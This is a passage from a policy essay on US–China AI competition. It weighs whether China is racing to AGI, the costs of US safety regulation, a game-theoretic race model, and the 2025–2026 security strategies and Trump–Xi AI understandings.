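They expect diminishing returns from self-improving AI, with electricity and hardware as the eventual limits. They also think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. That is plausible over the long run but less reassuring about the first year or two. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up makes a large but temporary lead harder to rule out than it was when they wrote in May 2026.

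Even a large lead is temporary unless the United States uses it to secure a lasting advantage. The pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the country would do with a year of AGI supremacy, and whether it would sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Aschenbrenner proposed that once China saw it would lose, Washington would offer to share the benefits and leave China's government alone in return for limits on dangerous AI. But China would have to accept its position without striking first, and many opponents of racing also want a deal that limits AI.

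Officials disagree about what winning the race means. David Sacks, while serving as Trump's AI adviser, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a goal about market share. A country can gain or lose market share every year, so this goal gives no reason to treat a delay caused by regulation as irreversible.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

China plainly competes in AI. Its 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping urged a national mobilization for self-reliance in AI hardware and software, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The dispute is over the narrower claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and use it to dominate the world.

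Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The best support for his view comes from Chinese policy. The government's broadest AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an aging population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has not pooled the country's compute, which a state effort to build AGI would probably require. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI".

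Jacob Helberg, a member of the 2024 commission, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's 793-page report contains no evidence for this claim, according to *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation to build it. The article compares the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

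There are also signs that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and Alibaba's head called it the company's main objective. China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He meant that competitors would automate his job even if he slowed down, and he added that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

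Chinese companies' aims are evidence of interest in AGI, but these companies have had far less money to pursue it than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from several funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The five-year plan is worded cautiously, and Liu described a race between companies. Public documents cannot rule out a secret program, although one large enough to matter would need a large number of scarce chips. On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI and some of its companies are pursuing AGI, but the government has not committed to a race for it.

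That could change, partly because of what Washington does. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Beijing has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is already racing. A Chinese participant at a July 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of the AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

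*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how such beliefs reinforce themselves. It compares how four sets of texts about DeepSeek treated chips, computing scale and openness in the months after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. The four sets are US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

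US officials thought DeepSeek's success showed that export controls on Nvidia chips were leaking and needed tightening, while Xinhuanet's writers took it as proof that the controls had failed. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Officials in both countries still believed in large-scale computing, although DeepSeek's R1 model had needed much less computing power than expected. Liu and Widder argue that governments use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, and then cite the results as proof of the race.

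Their comparison shows that one event could support opposite official stories, and that many people interested in technology cared about neither. But Reddit and Zhihu users are not typical of the two countries' publics. Liu and Widder also go too far in concluding that the race is not a fact, since how people talk about a model does not show what governments are building. Chinese state media have also been inconsistent. Xinhua celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead, but *Beyond Sputnik*, published by People's Daily in July 2026, blamed a "Cold War mentality" for Western talk of a new Sputnik moment.

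### What regulation costs

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that national security should decide AI policy, and asks whether deregulation improves national security. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. He argues that good rules often help innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires and who is liable. Much of his evidence comes from environmental law, where one literature review found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

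The analogy is limited because a carmaker that takes an extra year to develop a cleaner engine can still sell it, while a year's delay in frontier AI could erase most of the American lead. Even a well-designed rule can cause delays. The best reply to Abiri is therefore that the effect of regulation depends on the rule, and some rules would do real damage.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of particular laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous results. Based on the budgets of two nonprofit evaluators, the article estimates that testing costs about $25 million, a thousandth of the perhaps $25 billion or more it takes to train a leading model. People at AI companies suggested that the laws would add 1% once delay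 and complexity were included, and a further round of rules might add another 1%. If the United States can train a model ten times larger than China's best, a 2% cost reduces that to about 9.8 times.

These are rough guesses, and they cover only reporting and testing. A law that let regulators block a release until a developer proved its model safe could cost much more. The article itself identifies a different danger in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Such duties fall on thousands of users who may decide not to use AI at all, and China expects to be strongest at putting AI to use across the economy. So the race argument is stronger against some consumer and workplace rules than against the frontier safety bills that its supporters attack most often.

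Chip sales affect the balance far more than either kind of rule. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection that selling China a near-top Nvidia chip would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from 10–30x to about 2x. Anyone who opposes a 1% cost because of China but supports those sales is consistent only if they define winning much as Sacks does.

China's own regulation of AI also counts against the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes an AI executive who warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". If China regulates AI heavily and still threatens to overtake the United States, regulation cannot hold back AI development as much as the race argument implies.

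### Whether an American win is safer

The case for an American victory is partly about values and partly about safety. OpenAI contrasts AI "built on democratic principles" with authoritarian AI, and China's use of AI for surveillance lends some support to that contrast. On safety, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" some of a healthy lead, pausing to make its systems safe without being overtaken. Amodei's case for combining export controls with slower development relies on the same idea.

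Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States would show restraint. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home, and the administration has shown little interest in whether such a system would do what people want. If nobody can control it, it makes no difference which country built it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A government that holds this view would be unlikely to use its lead to work on safety.

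*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem mathematically. Teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

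Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. The follower gains nothing by cutting corners as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

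*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling the lead. Critics of the race can cite this result to argue for better relations, and supporters of export controls can cite it to argue for a larger lead.

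It also gives the argument against regulation its most defensible form. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, if the law forced the leader to a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.2, and the risk would rise from 70% to about 80%. A rule that binds only the leader can therefore backfire if it sets the leader back by more than its lead. But a smaller setback leaves the leader ahead, and on Astral Codex Ten's figures, the current safety laws use up a small fraction of the American lead.

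The model treats the lead and the level of enmity as separate and fixed, but policy can change both together. If Washington increased its lead from 0.3 to 0.6 through measures that also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 40%. In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so better intelligence about a rival does not necessarily make a race safer.

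Another problem with the race argument is that it treats the United States as one team. The leading American company's closest competitor is usually another American company, and Arbel and Tokson note that the laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month. The leader therefore has almost no lead it can give up to work on safety, however far behind China is. A domestic rule that binds all the American companies would let each be more careful without losing to the others, which is a reason for regulation that the race argument leaves out.

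The follower in the model can respond only by cutting back on safety. China could also sabotage or attack American data centers, and Rendall and colleagues think it might take that risk if it saw that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. A larger lead could therefore make war more likely even if it made an accident less likely.

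## The 2025 security strategy and the 2026 talks with China

While officials were citing a race with China to argue against regulating AI at home, the White House published a National Security Strategy in December 2025 that put much less emphasis on the rivalry. In 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping reached understandings on AI.

### Official language from 2022 to 2026

President Biden kept great power competition at the center of policy. His National Security Strategy of October 2022, published five days after the first major chip rule, described China as the only country with both the intent and, increasingly, the power to reshape the international order. Frances Brown notes in *Unpacking Trump's National Security Strategy* (Acton, Brechenmacher and colleagues, 2026) that Biden's officials combined this focus with calls for cooperation on problems that cross borders. The Pentagon's 2022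 defense strategy ranked competition with China first and with Russia second.

In Trump's second-term security strategy, dated November 2025 and released on December 4, the White House put migration and control of the Western Hemisphere first and rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination". China does not appear until page 19 of 29. The section on Asia calls economics "the ultimate stakes" and raises the possibility of a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". It no longer calls China a "revisionist power", as the 2017 strategy did.

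The 2025 strategy still uses some of the older vocabulary. "Strategic competition" appears once, in a passage on the military balance around Taiwan, and the section on the Middle East refers to "great power jockeying". Officials also still wanted a military able to stop an attack anywhere in the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

AI, a minor topic in the 2017 strategy, became more prominent in 2025. The White House said the country had a vital interest in seeing American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". It named AI among the fields that "will decide the future of military power", promised cheap energy partly to keep the American advantage in AI, and praised Trump for winning the Gulf states' support for "America's superior AI technology". It also suggested that countries which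 aligned their export controls with Washington's might get better trade terms and shared technology. All these passages concern keeping a lead or selling American products, and none mentions accidents or loss of control.

The Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, followed with its own *2026 National Defense Strategy* on January 23, 2026. In it, deterring China comes second to defending the homeland, and the stated goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". American officials had given Beijing such assurances in private but had not put them in recent published strategies, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*. The Pentagon also promised wider contacts with the Chinese military, but it called China the most powerful state relative to the United States since the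 19th century.

AI appears in the defense strategy once, "for factories, not warfighting", according to Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'* (2026). Technology came up more than 20 times in the 2018 strategy and more than 70 times in the 2022 strategy. Pettyjohn concluded that the Pentagon was betting it could out-produce China, a poor bet against a country with more shipyards and a larger industrial workforce. The omission of military AI is weak evidence that the Pentagon had lost interest in it, because Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a separate AI strategy the same month.

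### Whether the documents bind policy

Rebecca Lissner of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in Lissner, Freeman and colleagues' *Unpacking a Trump Twist of the National Security Strategy* that the "north star" of competition with China and Russia, around which the first Trump administration had built bipartisan agreement, "is gone". In Brookings' *Breaking down Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy*, Scott Anderson likewise read the new text as less intent on strategic competition and more open to spheres of influence, in which each great power dominates its own region. He thought the change of tone might reassure people who feared needless escalation, but that the worldview behind it could lead to larger changes later. Trachtenberg (2026), who had served in the Pentagon during Trump's first term, called the shift "a remarkable about face" in *Parsing the New National Security Strategy*.

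Others doubted that the 2025 strategy would guide policy. Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) describes a national security strategy as a public message and a set of instructions to the bureaucracy, which the president can ignore. It adds that the 2017 version was a compromise between Trump's closest supporters and cabinet members who wanted to moderate him. On that account, great power competition was never fully Trump's own idea. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thought the 2025 strategy was as likely to be forgotten as to prove foundational. It was reportedly written by one official, Michael Anton, who has since left the government. A crisis over Taiwan could also quickly put rivalry back at the center of foreign policy.

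The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Lissner also wrote that no document could discipline Trump's foreign policy, and the doubters accept that the wording changed. Why it changed remains unclear. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, internal debates about China reportedly delayed both strategies while the administration was negotiating over trade. Other CSIS analysis suggests that the Pentagon muted its language to give Trump flexibility before a planned visit to Beijing. If so, part of the softening was a bargaining position, which the administration could reverse if negotiations failed.

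Rivalry was no longer the organizing idea of US foreign policy, but officials kept using it for AI. Within about a week of the security strategy's release in December, Trump did say he would allow H200 sales to China, which fits the strategy's treatment of China as a trading partner and economic competitor. But his order against state AI laws kept the old language of a race. The AI Action Plan, with its goal of "global dominance", stayed in force after the White House had renounced global domination as a national aim. Nearly a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

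### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi reached a more definite result in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The AI commission had urged Washington in 2021 to seek such a pledge from Beijing. Neither government said what counts as control, and the narrow pledge does not cover AI that analyzes warning data for the person who decides.

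Trump and Xi discussed AI during Xi's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the Chinese state news agency's list of outcomes, on which AI is the seventh item. The governments agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. Axios reported the American announcement of the same two measures in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese list does not define an incident, name the offices to contact or give a date for opening the channel.

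The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Pentagon had promised this kind of contact in January, and it may matter more than the AI Dialogue if ships or drones collide.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same answer he gave a narrower rule, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This would let machines handle small engagements on their own, while the first rule would require a person's involvement every time an automated air defense system fired at an incoming missile.

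No written statement shows which rule the leaders meant, or whether they agreed to either. Voice of America found the agreement in none of the documents released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Chinese wording covers all AI and contains no specific commitments. Neither government has explained how an understanding on military AI would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

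The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader than the Lima pledge but much less firm. Beijing could deny Bessent's version without contradicting anything it had published, and a later American official could reinterpret it. The understanding's value depends on whether the two governments put it in writing, through either the AI Dialogue or the military memorandum.

### The case for cooperation and the replies

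In *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), Ryan Hass and Zach Balin of the Brookings Institution expected AI to add to the friction between the two countries and urged both governments to start managing the danger before it grew.

Supporters of talks can argue for them even if the two countries distrust each other, because each government has a selfish interest in the other's safety practices. If a military system mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, or a developer loses control of a powerful model, the damage may cross borders. An incident channel would help if an AI agent attacked a country's networks and the country could not tell whether a rival government had ordered the attack, a criminal had, or nobody had. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, and neither side would have to slow its research to provide one.

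Cold War precedents show that rivalry alone does not rule out agreements on safety. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed to rules to prevent incidents between their navies and to their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons. They made these agreements while arming opposite sides in other countries' wars.

Arms control has worked less well where cheating was easy to hide. Limits on missiles were workable because the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos by satellite. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program after signing it. AI software is closer to biological weapons in this respect, because a model can be stored on any server and copying it leaves no trace. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions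 is especially hard to check. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds would satisfy the wording, and an outsider could not tell that officer from one who weighed each strike.

Verification is a smaller problem for some agreements than for others. Limits on compute would be easier to monitor than limits on what a model does, because large data centers need many chips and a lot of electricity. Nothing announced in 2026 moves toward limits on compute, however. An incident channel needs no inspectors, but the other side may not answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

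Skeptics also argue that talks give China time to catch up, since Beijing could offer meetings and persuade Washington to delay new controls. CSIS's analysis of the defense strategy similarly warns that China will promote the idea of a reset in the hope that Washington overlooks its pressure on American allies. The first Trump administration cut back military contacts because it thought many of them did not benefit the United States. The objection is strong against a deal to slow AI development, because a side that cheated would gain an advantage. It is much weaker against talks about accidents, since American companies would keep working at full speed during them.

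The worry that the United States will give China better chips in exchange for cooperation on AI is harder to answer, because Trump negotiates over trade, technology and security with Xi at the same meetings. The order of events so far does not support it. Trump approved H200 sales months before the September agreement on AI, and the administration tightened its rules on remote access in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said afterward that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it. He also insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Keeping the two separate will be harder in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of their tariff truce. China could easily add a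 request for better chips to those negotiations.

### Jobs, power bills and children

American voters have other complaints about AI. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well, which made strong legislation more likely, if Trump is willing to sign it.

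Pointing to the rivalry with China does little to answer these complaints. Parents worried about a chatbot have no reason to worry less because an American company made it. Electricity is the most awkward issue for people who want to win the AI race, because the data centers that local residents oppose also give the United States its advantage in compute. Towns that refuse to host them could slow American AI more than the current safety laws do.

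The administration has also moved a little toward oversight. On September 29, 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by January 31, 2027. The White House asked for these commitments even though they apply to American companies and not to their Chinese competitors, which is what the race argument warns against. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could withdraw if it thought an audit was making it fall behind.
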